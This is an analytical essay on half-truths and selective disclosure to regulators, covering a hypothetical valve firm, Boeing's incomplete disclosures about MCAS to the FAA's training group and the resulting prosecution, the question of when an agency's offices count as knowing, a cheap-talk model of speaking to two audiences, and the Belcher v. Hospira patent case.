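In the first version of the valve example, the form asks how many tests the firm ran, and the firm enters "eight" although it ran ten and the valve failed two. The firm could argue that it ran eight tests and then two more, but that defence would probably fail under the footnote in Bronston about the shop. If the firm knew the real number and willfully gave the wrong one, it would probably have broken section 1001, because the missing tests are material to a decision about safety.

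In the second version, the form has only an open box for evidence of reliability, and the firm writes "eight successful tests". The number is true but lacks its qualifier, so the answer closely resembles the list of two streets. Section 529 would treat it as fraudulent if the firm knew that it was misleading. A prosecutor relying on a law that bans only false statements would have more trouble, and would have to argue, as Alito did about the cookies, that in context the firm had claimed a clean record. To prove concealment under section 1001, the prosecutor would also need a statute, regulation or form that required the firm to report failures.

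Suppose the form asks how many tests the valve failed, and the firm leaves the space blank. An unanswered question is usually a pure omission, and the official can see the gap and ask about it, as Bronston's questioner could have done. But under Macquarie, silence is a pure omission only if the circumstances give it no particular meaning. If the instructions tell applicants to leave the space blank when they have nothing to report, the blank means "none", and the firm has in effect given a false answer.

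The question on the form may also create a duty to disclose, which was missing in Safavian. The judge in Craig's case noted that concealment requires an affirmative act, but that deliberately withholding a fact despite a duty to disclose it can qualify. Even so, a jury might doubt that a firm concealed much by leaving an answer visibly blank.

In the last version, the statement goes out of date. The firm had run only eight tests when it applied, and the two failures came a week later, before the agency decided. The statement was true when the firm made it, so a law against false statements does not cover it. In a private sale, section 551 would require the firm to disclose the failures before the deal closed. Under section 1001, prosecutors would have to find a specific rule that required applicants to update their files.

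The firm would be in a weaker position if it had foreseen the failures. In *Orchard Hotel LLC v D.A.B. Group LLC*, a New York court considered a lender's statement that money for a building contract was available, which was true at the time. The contractor alleged that the lender knew the money would not last for the whole contract and knew the contractor was relying on having it throughout. The court held that these allegations could support a claim that the statement was a half-truth. By the same reasoning, a valve firm that reported eight successes while knowing that the seals would fail within a month could not defend itself by saying that its report was true on the date it applied.

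### Can any omission become a half-truth?

A lawyer can nearly always find a statement that a missing fact makes misleading. Macquarie said nothing about the sulphur rule, but any remark in its filings about demand for storage might be misleading without mention of the rule. Mann points out that Moab might rewrite its complaint in this way, and for that reason doubts that the decision will matter much. The objection is stronger for an application to a safety regulator, because submitting one arguably implies that the product is safe. If that implied claim counts as a statement, every unfavourable fact the firm omits turns the application into a half-truth.

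Courts require a closer connection between the statement and the missing fact. Under Macquarie, the person suing has to point to particular words and show how the omission made them misleading. Junius suggests that the missing fact should be of the same kind as those disclosed. The seller's list of two streets implied something about Rutledge Street, a risk "like in kind" that it left out, but would have implied nothing about the drains. Under Safavian, at least in criminal cases, starting to speak does not by itself create a duty to disclose everything relevant.

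This answer rules out the most extreme version of the objection, in which the application as a whole implies that nothing is wrong. It works less well when the statement is broad. "The valve is 40 millimetres wide" needs almost no qualification, but dozens of facts could qualify "the valve performs reliably", and judges have no formula for deciding which ones the firm had to include. They have to ask what a reasonable reader would have understood the words to cover, and reasonable judges will sometimes disagree.

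The distinction also gives firms a reason to say less. Under a rule like the one in Macquarie, a firm that reports some of its test results takes a legal risk that a firm reporting none avoids, even though the second has told the official less. The Supreme Court replied that the Securities and Exchange Commission could still enforce Item 303 directly against a company that kept quiet. That reply works only if the agency has a rule requiring the missing information.

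## What Boeing told each part of the FAA about MCAS

Boeing gave two parts of the FAA different information about the 737 MAX, much as the valve firm gave the design office its full test log but told the installation office only about "eight successful tests". The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushes the nose down. During the FAA's review, Boeing changed MCAS to act in many more situations. It told some of the staff assessing airworthiness about the change, but the staff who set pilot training still had the old description. Two of the aircraft later crashed after MCAS activated, killing 346 people.

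The main source on what Boeing told the FAA's training staff is the Statement of Facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2025 agreement with Boeing. Boeing accepted the statement as true and promised not to contradict it in public. But the document supports a single charge, that two of Boeing's technical pilots conspired to deceive the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), and it contains little about senior managers or the FAA's engineers. "Boeing Employee-1" in the statement is Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, so the passages about his intentions are Boeing's admissions, and no court has found them to be true.

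### A software fix and a training target

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737 NG and mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose pitch up during a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew turn at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound). Passenger flights do not normally make such turns, but test pilots must make them during certification, and the FAA could have refused to approve the aircraft because of the pitch-up. Boeing created MCAS to bring the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

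The AEG had to compare the MAX with the 737 NG and decide how much "differences training" a pilot would need to move between them. The training levels run from A, the lightest, to E. Level B is mostly a computer course that a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator. The AEG publishes its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report, which also contains information about the aircraft's systems that the manufacturer must put into manuals and training materials for US airlines. The manuals therefore did not have to mention MCAS unless the report did.

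Level B training was much cheaper for airlines than Level D, which required simulators. Simulators cost millions of dollars, pilots have to travel to them, and an airline can lose revenue while its pilots are training. An airline that already flew the 737 NG would therefore save money by choosing the MAX over a rival aircraft, as long as the AEG required no more than Level B. Boeing made staying within Level B one of its stated objectives in designing the aircraft. In November 2014 another technical pilot wrote to Forkner that "nothing can jepordize level b". A month later Forkner wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, he would get the blame for costing it "tens of millions of dollars". Boeing and the prosecutors later put the company's savings on simulator training at $243.6 million.

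Some Boeing employees had worried about MCAS and training since at least 2013, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. At a meeting that year, employees discussed the risk that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system on the 737. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan.

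The Speed Trim description was technically accurate, because MCAS is part of the speed trim system. But Boeing had never put MCAS on a commercial aircraft, and it moved the stabiliser faster than Speed Trim did. In 2020 Boeing replied to the committee that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it "new". The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system's existence. An official who had heard that MCAS was new had some reason to ask what was new about it, so the Speed Trim description is a weaker example of a half-truth than what Forkner later wrote to the AEG. The 2013 minutes are still good evidence that employees chose the description because of how they expected regulators to react to it.

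### How the AEG's information went out of date

In June 2015, Forkner and other Boeing employees briefed the AEG on MCAS and said it could activate only during a high-speed wind-up turn. Forkner and a colleague later repeated this to an AEG employee. The description matched the design at the time.

Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly at lower speeds when it was close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Boeing responded by expanding MCAS so that it could activate between about Mach 0.2 and Mach 0.8 when the aircraft registered a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This was nearly the aircraft's entire speed range, including takeoff and landing speeds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the new version could also move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees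 in the original design.

In the committee's timeline, the programme's two most senior managers approved the redesign at 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 a.m., Forkner emailed an AEG official asking permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual and training material. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", the range of conditions that pilots meet in ordinary flight. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

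The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the email, though the timing looks suspicious. Both managers thought someone should have told him, but neither was certain anyone had. If nobody had, Forkner gave the AEG out-of-date information in good faith that morning, although his managers already knew about the redesign.

On 16 August 2016 the AEG provisionally chose Level B, still believing that MCAS worked only in high-speed wind-up turns. Forkner told colleagues that the MAX's managers were "VERY happy", and noted that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". On 10 November he argued against a different change to the flight controls, saying that telling the regulators about a new difference would be "a huge threat" to the training decision. He therefore understood that a change to the flight controls could threaten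 Level B a few days before he learned about the change to MCAS.

On 15 November Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when he noticed MCAS operating at low speed. He sent the other technical pilot a "shocker alert", saying MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2 and "running rampant in the sim on me". He added that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them about the change.

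By the traditional definition of lying, the colleague was right, because Forkner had believed what he told the AEG. But from that day both men knew that the AEG's information was wrong. Boeing has admitted that the two men also understood they were responsible for updating the AEG on relevant changes to the flight controls. This responsibility resembles the duty to correct in private transactions. The AEG had not yet made its final decision, so there was still time to correct the mistake.

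Around this time, Forkner asked a senior engineer about MCAS, and the engineer confirmed that it could activate outside high-speed wind-up turns. Shortly after the simulator session, the AEG employee from the 2015 briefing asked Forkner how it had gone. Boeing has admitted that Forkner deliberately kept the expansion from this employee. The Statement of Facts does not include his reply, which was a half-truth if he said the session had gone well and closer to a pure omission if he changed the subject.

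### "We agreed not to reference MCAS"

On 17 November 2016 the AEG sent Forkner and two colleagues a draft of its Flight Standardization Board report that mentioned MCAS. Five days later one of the colleagues returned it with Boeing's proposed changes, including a deletion that Forkner had explained by writing, "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope." He repeated the request on 17 January 2017, writing "Delete MCAS, recall we decided we weren't going to cover it", and gave the same reason.

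The beginning of the November sentence is true, because the AEG had agreed to leave MCAS out. The rest is also true if Forkner was only recalling why the AEG had agreed. If he was describing MCAS as it stood in November 2016, it seems false, since the system could now activate at nearly any speed. The present tense of "it's" favours the second reading. Even then, Forkner's defenders could argue that MCAS still activated only at a high angle of attack, which airline pilots rarely reach, and so remained outside the normal envelope.

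The sentence is a half-truth even if this defence succeeds, because reminding a colleague of an agreement and the reason for it implies that the reason still holds. The AEG had agreed on the understanding that MCAS operated only in a manoeuvre passengers would never experience. Forkner knew this was no longer true, but the AEG did not.

Forkner's request for the deletion would have lost its justification if he had included the missing fact. It would have read, "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope, but it now works at low speeds too." The valve firm, by contrast, could have admitted its two failures and still had an application, though a weaker one.

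The wording also made the omission hard to spot. An AEG official who doubted that the two sides had agreed could check the earlier emails and find that they had. A new claim about how MCAS worked might have led the official to ask an engineer. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later recommended that the AEG formally document its approvals, and lists the recommendation as open. A written record of why the AEG had agreed to drop MCAS might have prompted someone to check whether the reason still applied.

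Boeing could not have got the same result by keeping quiet, because the draft already mentioned MCAS and somebody had to ask the AEG to take it out and give a reason. Boeing has admitted that the AEG relied on Boeing's "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions" when it deleted the information. A conspiracy charge under section 371 requires deceit, so prosecutors did not have to settle whether Forkner's sentence was literally false.

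The AEG's report, published on 5 July 2017, required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Forkner, his fellow technical pilot and their team had already sent airlines drafts of the report, the manuals and the training materials, which also omitted MCAS. Southwest Airlines knew that the system existed because Forkner and a colleague had shown the airline two slides on it in 2014, but those slides described the original design.

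On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated too high an angle of attack, and MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The AEG learned about the expansion only after the crash. The other technical pilot, who had succeeded Forkner as chief, told the AEG employee that he had not known about it either, but the 2016 chat shows that he had.

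He also caused Boeing to tell the AEG in a presentation that the two sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. Like Forkner's sentence, this was accurate but incomplete. The presentation did not mention the 2016 chat or that the AEG had agreed without relevant information. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after MCAS activated on a false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

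### Who at the FAA knew

In the Statement of Facts, Boeing admits that it disclosed the expansion of MCAS only to FAA personnel responsible for airworthiness. This does not mean that everyone working on airworthiness knew about it. But the admission makes it easy to divide the FAA into an airworthiness side that knew and a training side that did not, as accounts of the case often do.

The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) compiled a detailed timeline of the certification and found that knowledge of the change to MCAS was uneven within the FAA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. Boeing had not submitted any documents to the FAA detailing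 the change.

One of those engineers had reviewed the system safety assessment, Boeing's analysis of what could go wrong and how serious it would be. He said he was unaware of the system's increased power when he recommended letting Boeing oversee it, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The FAA can delegate such work to authorised employees of the manufacturer. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and by March 2017 it had delegated all 91. If the engineer's account is right, the FAA relied on an outdated description of MCAS when it gave up its own review, as the AEG did when it chose Level B.

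| Group | Its task | What it knew about the expansion before the Lion Air crash |
|---|---|---|
| FAA flight-test staff | Testing the aircraft in flight | They knew about it. |
| FAA certification engineers | Reviewing safety assessments and deciding what to delegate | Key engineers said they did not know. Boeing gave them no certification document detailing it. |
| AEG | Setting minimum pilot training and deciding which systems its report should cover | It did not know. Boeing had briefed it on the original design. |
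| Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA | Approving the work that the FAA had delegated | At least four worked on or received Boeing's internal documents on MCAS. |

The paperwork supports the FAA engineers who said that nobody had told them, although after two crashes they had an obvious reason to say so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation experts, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe how MCAS worked at low speeds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes the panel's conclusion that information about MCAS was "so fragmented" and reached such "disconnected groups" that its implications were difficult to recognise.

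Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA about the wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA personnel had seen the new version operate during test flights. The committee's staff agreed that some communications included the change. This is compatible with what the engineers said, because a test pilot who watches MCAS operate at low speed has no particular reason to think that a colleague reviewing the safety assessment is still working from the old design.

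Boeing apparently never shared some facts about MCAS with any part of the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The two managers who had approved the redesign told the committee they had not known about the finding either.

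Boeing seems to have told nobody at the FAA that a pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a test. Taken alone, this was a pure omission rather than selective disclosure. But Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond within four seconds. If it presented that assumption to the FAA without mentioning the test result, the omission became a half-truth.

The inspector general's findings make Boeing's disclosure look worse, because fewer people at the FAA knew than the Statement of Facts might suggest, which weakens any argument that "the FAA knew". But the findings also make the disclosure look less calculated. A company that wanted only to protect Level B had less reason to withhold information from certification engineers, unless it feared that they would alert the AEG. Some of the gaps may have come from poor communication, in the FAA as well as at Boeing. The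 evidence that Boeing deliberately deceived the AEG therefore comes mainly from the messages and emails of November 2016 and January 2017, and much less from the fact that some parts of the FAA knew more than others.

The engineers' ignorance did not necessarily mean that Boeing had broken a certification rule. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process had contributed to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Congress tightened the disclosure rules for manufacturers in December 2020.

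### The case against Boeing

On 7 January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, accusing it of obstructing the work of the AEG rather than the FAA as a whole. The same day they filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to its terms. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, equal to its savings on simulator training, plus $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of those who died.

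In May 2024 the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. The problems it cited were in manufacturing. For instance, workers at a South Carolina factory had falsely stamped records to show that they had completed steps on the 787. Boeing relies on such records when it certifies to the FAA that an aircraft is airworthy.

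Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, rejected the deal in December 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement instead on 29 May 2025. It set the total penalty at $487.2 million, twice Boeing's savings, and credited the half Boeing had already paid. Boeing also had to provide another $444.5 million for the families and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The company admitted that its conduct had violated section 371 but avoided a conviction.

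O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, as Bloomberg's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025) reported. Some of the families asked a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to overturn the dismissal and both agreements. It refused on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The court held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement, which had stopped binding anyone once Boeing breached it, was therefore moot. It also held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal.

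The families had also accused the prosecutors of misleading them. On a video call in May 2025, prosecutors told the families they could ask their lawyers about the judge's power to refuse a dismissal, and that the department would support their right to address him. The families took this to mean that the department would wait for his ruling before signing anything with Boeing, but it signed an agreement about two weeks later. The Fifth Circuit found that the prosecutors had never suggested they would wait, and had explained that signing an agreement would require them to seek dismissal.

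The families' lawyer objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the Fifth Circuit had rejected their challenge to the 2021 agreement in 2023 as premature and was now rejecting it as too late. On 22 May 2026 the court declined to rehear the case, and on 18 June it issued its final mandate, which left the charge against Boeing dismissed without a trial.

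## Whether telling one office counts as telling the agency

Prosecutors accused Boeing of deceiving the AEG, but other FAA staff knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS. A company in that position can argue that it did not deceive the agency at all:

1. The company told some of the agency's officials about the fact.
2. Whatever officials learn in their work, the agency knows.
3. A company cannot deceive anyone about something they already know.
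4. So the company did not deceive the agency.

Boeing gave up this defence when it admitted the charge, but it is still worth testing because any company that deals with a large agency could use it.

### What the officials knew

Whether the first premise is true depends on which fact the company means. An official could know that MCAS now worked at low speeds without knowing how far it could move the stabiliser or how dangerous a false activation would be. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing had not reported to the FAA "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020).

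That finding and the certification engineers' statements that nobody had told them weaken the claim that the FAA knew about the redesign as a whole. But the AEG most needed to know about the new speed range, and Boeing did tell some of the airworthiness staff about that, so the first premise is true on this point.

### What imputation is for

An organisation has no mind, so the law needs a rule for deciding what it knows. Imputation protects outsiders who deal with an organisation through its staff. A tenant who reports a gas leak to the building's manager has told the landlord, even if the manager forgets to pass the message on. Without this rule, a landlord could avoid responsibility by hiring managers who never reported anything. The landlord chose the manager and can demand regular reports, so it is fair for the landlord to bear the risk that the manager says nothing.

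The rule has limits. US courts generally impute a fact to the employer only if it matters to the employee's own duties, so telling the landlord's accountant about the leak might not count. An outsider who knows that the employee is working against the employer usually can't rely on the rule either. Neither limit weakens the defence much here, because MCAS's speed range mattered to the work of the people who flight-tested the aircraft, and nobody has suggested that they were working against the FAA.

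It is less clear that the rule carries over to government. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gabelli v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2013), the commission sought penalties for fraud and wanted its five-year time limit to run from the day it discovered the fraud. The justices held that the limit runs from when the fraud occurs. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that agencies often have "hundreds of employees, dozens of offices and several levels of leadership" (Hurley and Ingram, 2013, *Supreme Court Limits When SEC Can Levy Fraud Penalties*). He asked when, in such a case, "the government" knows of a violation. Roberts was explaining why courts would struggle to apply a time limit that depended on the answer, and he did not answer the question himself. The second premise is therefore not settled for agencies, though *Gabelli* does not refute it.

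A worse problem for the defence is that "know" changes meaning between the second premise and the third. Suppose the landlord, who is abroad, later calls the tenant who told the manager about the leak. The tenant wants to avoid a visit from repairmen and says everything is fine. The law may treat the landlord as knowing about the leak, and may make him pay if the building burns down. But he believes the building is safe, and the tenant has just deceived him.

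Imputation determines who bears the consequences of a fact. It doesn't give anyone a true belief, which is what protects a person from deception. The second premise is plausible only if "knows" means "counts as knowing", and the third only if it means "actually believes". If a defender uses "counts as knowing" throughout, the third premise is false, as the landlord's case shows.

### The office that makes the decision

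On a rival view, the deceived party is the office whose work the deception affects. Prosecutors took this view of Boeing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2021) named the AEG itself as the government agency whose "lawful function" Boeing had obstructed, so prosecutors did not have to show that nobody else at the FAA knew the truth.

This fits section 371, which protects the functions of government. A flight-test pilot who knew about the new speed range could not have raised the training level, because that was the AEG's decision. Section 371 also punishes an agreement to deceive whether or not the deception succeeds, so the offence would stand even if an official elsewhere knew the truth.

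Counting each office separately is reasonable only if the fact bears on a decision that the office is responsible for and the company was dishonest in its dealings with that office. Otherwise, every disclosure to a large agency would be incomplete, because somebody there wouldn't have heard about a given fact, and prosecutors could always find a victim. The AEG case meets both conditions, since Boeing has admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that its two technical pilots knew the AEG was relying on them for everything relevant to its report.

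The government also makes promises office by office. The 2025 agreement not to prosecute Boeing binds only the two Justice Department offices that signed it, not the rest of the department, other federal agencies or any state or foreign authority. Boeing can ask the two offices to tell those other bodies that it has cooperated. Lawyers write such clauses to limit a promise, and the clauses have no bearing on whether an agency knows what one of its offices knows. But a company that negotiates on these terms should know that a federal agency is made up of separate offices.

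### What companies can fairly reply

A company that told one office and said nothing to another can ask which rule required the second disclosure. The judges in Safavian insisted on fair notice before punishing someone for silence, and the same concern applies here. That argument is much weaker once the company makes a statement to the second office, because the company can tell without a regulation that an official who reads "it's outside normal operating envelope" will assume it describes the current design.

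Companies may also be unsure which office needs which fact. Boeing had divided its staff to match the FAA's offices, so the technical pilots gave information to the AEG and a separate group gave it to the officials who judged airworthiness. Each group could easily have assumed that reporting a change to MCAS was the other's responsibility. This might explain why the AEG heard nothing in March 2016, when Forkner may not have known about the redesign himself, but it does not explain his silence after he found out in November. Boeing has since introduced procedures for coordinating its formal communications with regulators, and it could have done so earlier.

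The strongest reply is that the agency had failings of its own. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the inspector general's 2021 audit listed communication gaps among the FAA's problems, and that the FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations. The FAA was also short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, asked in the letter that opens its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) whether inadequate communication was part of the reason nobody had addressed the possible consequences of making MCAS more aggressive.

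Hart went further in a call with reporters, saying his panel had found no evidence that Boeing deliberately tried to mislead regulators and blaming poor communication, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019). But the panel was reviewing how the FAA had certified the flight controls, not investigating the technical pilots, and prosecutors charged Boeing 15 months later. Hart's explanation is compatible with Boeing's admissions, because poor communication could have caused a mistake that two pilots later chose not to correct.

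An agency that fails to share information deserves some of the blame for the bad decisions that follow. That is a reason to reform the agency, but it doesn't entitle a company to exploit a gap the company knows about.

### Four ways of telling both offices

In the valve example, both the design office and the installation office need to know about the two failed tests. Suppose the firm sends the full log to the design office and asks it to forward a copy to the installation office, but the design office forgets. The firm has not deceived the installation office, because it honestly tried to inform that office through a channel it had reason to trust. The firm would be wise to ask for confirmation. If it later learns that the copy never arrived, having asked the design office is no longer enough.

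Suppose the firm sends the log to the design office without any such request, knowing that the two offices never talk. Each office receives the same paperwork as before, apart from one line in a covering letter. But this firm expects the installation office to remain ignorant, and may even have told the design office partly so that it could later claim to have been open. Saying nothing to the installation office may still be lawful unless a rule required the firm to speak. But if the firm writes to that office about "eight successful tests", having sent the log to the design office does not excuse that statement.

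A third firm writes to the installation office, "The design office has our full test record." This is true, and a curious official can learn from it where to look, which is more help than silence. But it can also suggest that somebody competent has checked the record and found nothing that fitters need to worry about. The firm could prevent that impression by adding "including two failures". If it leaves those words out, hoping the official will feel reassured and not look, the sentence is a half-truth.

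The last firm sends both offices the same 900-page file. The firm reports "eight successful tests" in the summary and puts the two failures in a table on page 612. The summary misleads anyone who reads only the summary, and the firm wrote it for such readers, even though it can say that it told everyone everything. A file with no summary of the tests would be harder to criticise, since a thorough official would eventually reach the table.

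Length alone is poor evidence of bad faith, because complicated products require a lot of documentation. Hart's panel found the MAX's documentation "extensive and fragmented", according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), but did not take this as a sign of deceit. It would be stronger evidence of bad faith if the firm had put its successes on the first page and labelled its failed tests "calibration runs".

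### Why a private claim can differ from a public one

Sending everyone the same account can make it more believable as well as more complete. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and makes a claim to two listeners. The claim is "cheap talk", meaning that making it carries no direct penalty and the listeners cannot verify it. Each listener then acts on their beliefs, and both actions affect the speaker.

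A drug company has a formula that is either new or old. The Patent Office grants a patent only if it believes the formula is new. The patent is worth 5 to the company if the formula really is new, but only 2 if it is old, because a rival might get the patent overturned. The FDA approves the drug quickly only if it believes the formula is old, and quick approval is worth 3 either way. The table gives the company's gain or loss when an agency believes the truth instead of the opposite.

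| What is true | Patent Office believes the truth | FDA believes the truth | Both believe the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula is new | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| The formula is old | −2 | +3 | +1 |

A minus sign marks a temptation to lie. In private, the company would tell the Patent Office that the formula is new even when it is old, and tell the FDA that it is old even when it is new, so neither agency would learn anything from the claim. If both agencies hear the same claim, the company has to choose between the patent and quick approval. When the formula is new, saying so wins a patent worth 5 and gives up quick approval worth 3. When it is old, saying so wins quick approval worth 3 and gives up a patent worth 2. The company does better with the truth in both cases, so both agencies can believe it.

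Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They write the speaker's gains from the first listener's true belief as v₁ and v₂, one for each possible state of the world, and those from the second listener's as w₁ and w₂. Honest private talk requires that neither v₁ nor v₂ be negative with the first listener, and that neither w₁ nor w₂ be negative with the second. Honest public talk requires only that neither v₁ + w₁ nor v₂ + w₂ be negative. A speaker who would be honest with each listener separately will therefore be honest with both together, but the reverse does not hold.

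Publicity does not always help. If a patent on an old formula were worth 4, the company would say "new" in public whatever the truth, and nobody could rely on it. A second audience can also prevent candour that was possible in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Their example is a letter of recommendation, which may be less honest if the writer knows that its subject will read it. A company might likewise be franker with an agency's engineers if its investors were not listening. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, extended the model to a speaker with three possible types and found further cases where private talk conveys information and public talk cannot.

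A company may also prefer that the agencies never share what it tells them. Suppose that, without any credible information, the Patent Office would grant the patent and the FDA would approve the drug quickly. The company then gets both benefits by revealing nothing, and would lose one of them by making a credible public claim. Someone else therefore has to require it to make the same claims to both agencies, because it has no reason to do so voluntarily.

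Farrell and Gibbons's model leaves out reputation, as well as regulators' ability to inspect test logs and punish lies. It fits descriptions such as "minor change" or "outside normal operating envelope" better than it fits data. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, provides some experimental support for the model's central idea. In their laboratory game, adding a second audience changed communication between the sender and the first audience.

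Boeing's incentives resembled the drug company's. It had a reason to tell the airworthiness staff that MCAS now worked at low speeds, since this was its remedy for the poor handling near a stall, but also a reason to keep this from the AEG, which might have required more training. Briefing both groups together would have made it much harder for Boeing to give the AEG the old description.

### "Old" to one agency and "critical" to another

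A real company, Belcher Pharmaceuticals, made both of the drug company's claims. In 2012 it asked the FDA to approve an injection of epinephrine (adrenaline). The drug degrades through oxidation and through racemisation, in which its molecules turn into a weaker mirror-image form. A more acidic solution slows oxidation but speeds up racemisation, so manufacturers look for a pH that balances the two.

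According to the Federal Circuit's *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc.* (2021), Belcher based its application on an existing product made by a Swiss company, Sintetica. Sintetica's product had a pH of 2.8 to 3.3 during manufacture. Belcher called this the "old" range and proposed a "new" range of 2.4 to 2.6, which it described to the FDA as a very minor change. The FDA asked how the new range would affect racemisation. Belcher's consultants warned that departing from the old range would delay approval, and Belcher went back to it.

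Belcher's chief executive meanwhile applied for a patent on a formulation with a pH of 2.8 to 3.3. The examiner at first rejected it as obvious because an earlier Canadian application covered a pH range of 2.2 to 5.0. The company's side replied that the narrower range was "critical" and had unexpectedly reduced racemisation. The examiner allowed the patent for that reason.

When a rival, Hospira, sought approval for its own epinephrine injection, Belcher sued for infringement. Hospira answered that the patent was unenforceable because of inequitable conduct, meaning that the applicant had withheld material information from the Patent Office to deceive it. Information is material if the Patent Office would have refused the claim had it known. The challenger must prove intent by clear and convincing evidence, and intent to deceive must be the single most reasonable inference from that evidence.

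The evidence centred on Darren Rubin, Belcher's chief science officer, who had worked on both applications. Rubin knew that Belcher had called the range "old". He also knew about a competing product already on the market, and tests of three batches had shown pH values of 2.9, 2.9 and 3.1. He did not tell the Patent Office about any of this. At trial he said he had thought the earlier products were irrelevant because they contained a larger surplus of the active ingredient. The trial judge did not believe him and held the patent unenforceable, and the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, agreed in September 2021.

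Belcher's openness with the FDA did not protect it and instead helped Hospira, because it proved what Rubin knew when he dealt with the Patent Office. The appeal judges observed that the supposed improvement was already "within the public domain, just not before the examiner". They did not discuss whether the FDA's knowledge might count as the Patent Office's, and the idea seems far-fetched. Yet the two agencies belong to one government, just as the AEG and the flight-test staff belong to one FAA. Anyone who defends the "agency knew" argument has to explain why one office's knowledge counts as known to other offices in the same agency but not to other agencies.

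The head of an agency can order two of its offices to share their files, while the FDA and the Patent Office answer to different departments. Drug companies' submissions to the FDA are also often confidential, as Mondaq's *The USPTO's Increasing Focus on FDA Submissions and the Duty of Disclosure* points out, so a patent examiner may have no way to find a contradiction. But these are differences of degree, because an FAA office that never receives another office's files is not much better placed than the examiner.

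The Belcher case is an imperfect guide to Boeing's. Patent applicants have a duty to disclose material information, so Hospira did not need to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The trial judge also called Belcher's argument about the critical range "false", which makes it worse than a half-truth. Belcher lost its patent rights but faced no criminal charge.

Eight days after the Federal Circuit's decision, Senators Patrick Leahy and Thom Tillis asked the Patent Office to reduce conflicting statements to federal agencies. The office responded in July 2022 with a notice, *Duties of Disclosure and Reasonable Inquiry During Examination, Reexamination, and Reissue*. Under it, applicants should make sure what they tell the Patent Office about an invention is consistent with what they tell other agencies. Giving material information to the FDA while withholding it from the Patent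 Office violates the duty of disclosure. A party that discovers an error or inconsistency in an earlier position must promptly correct it.

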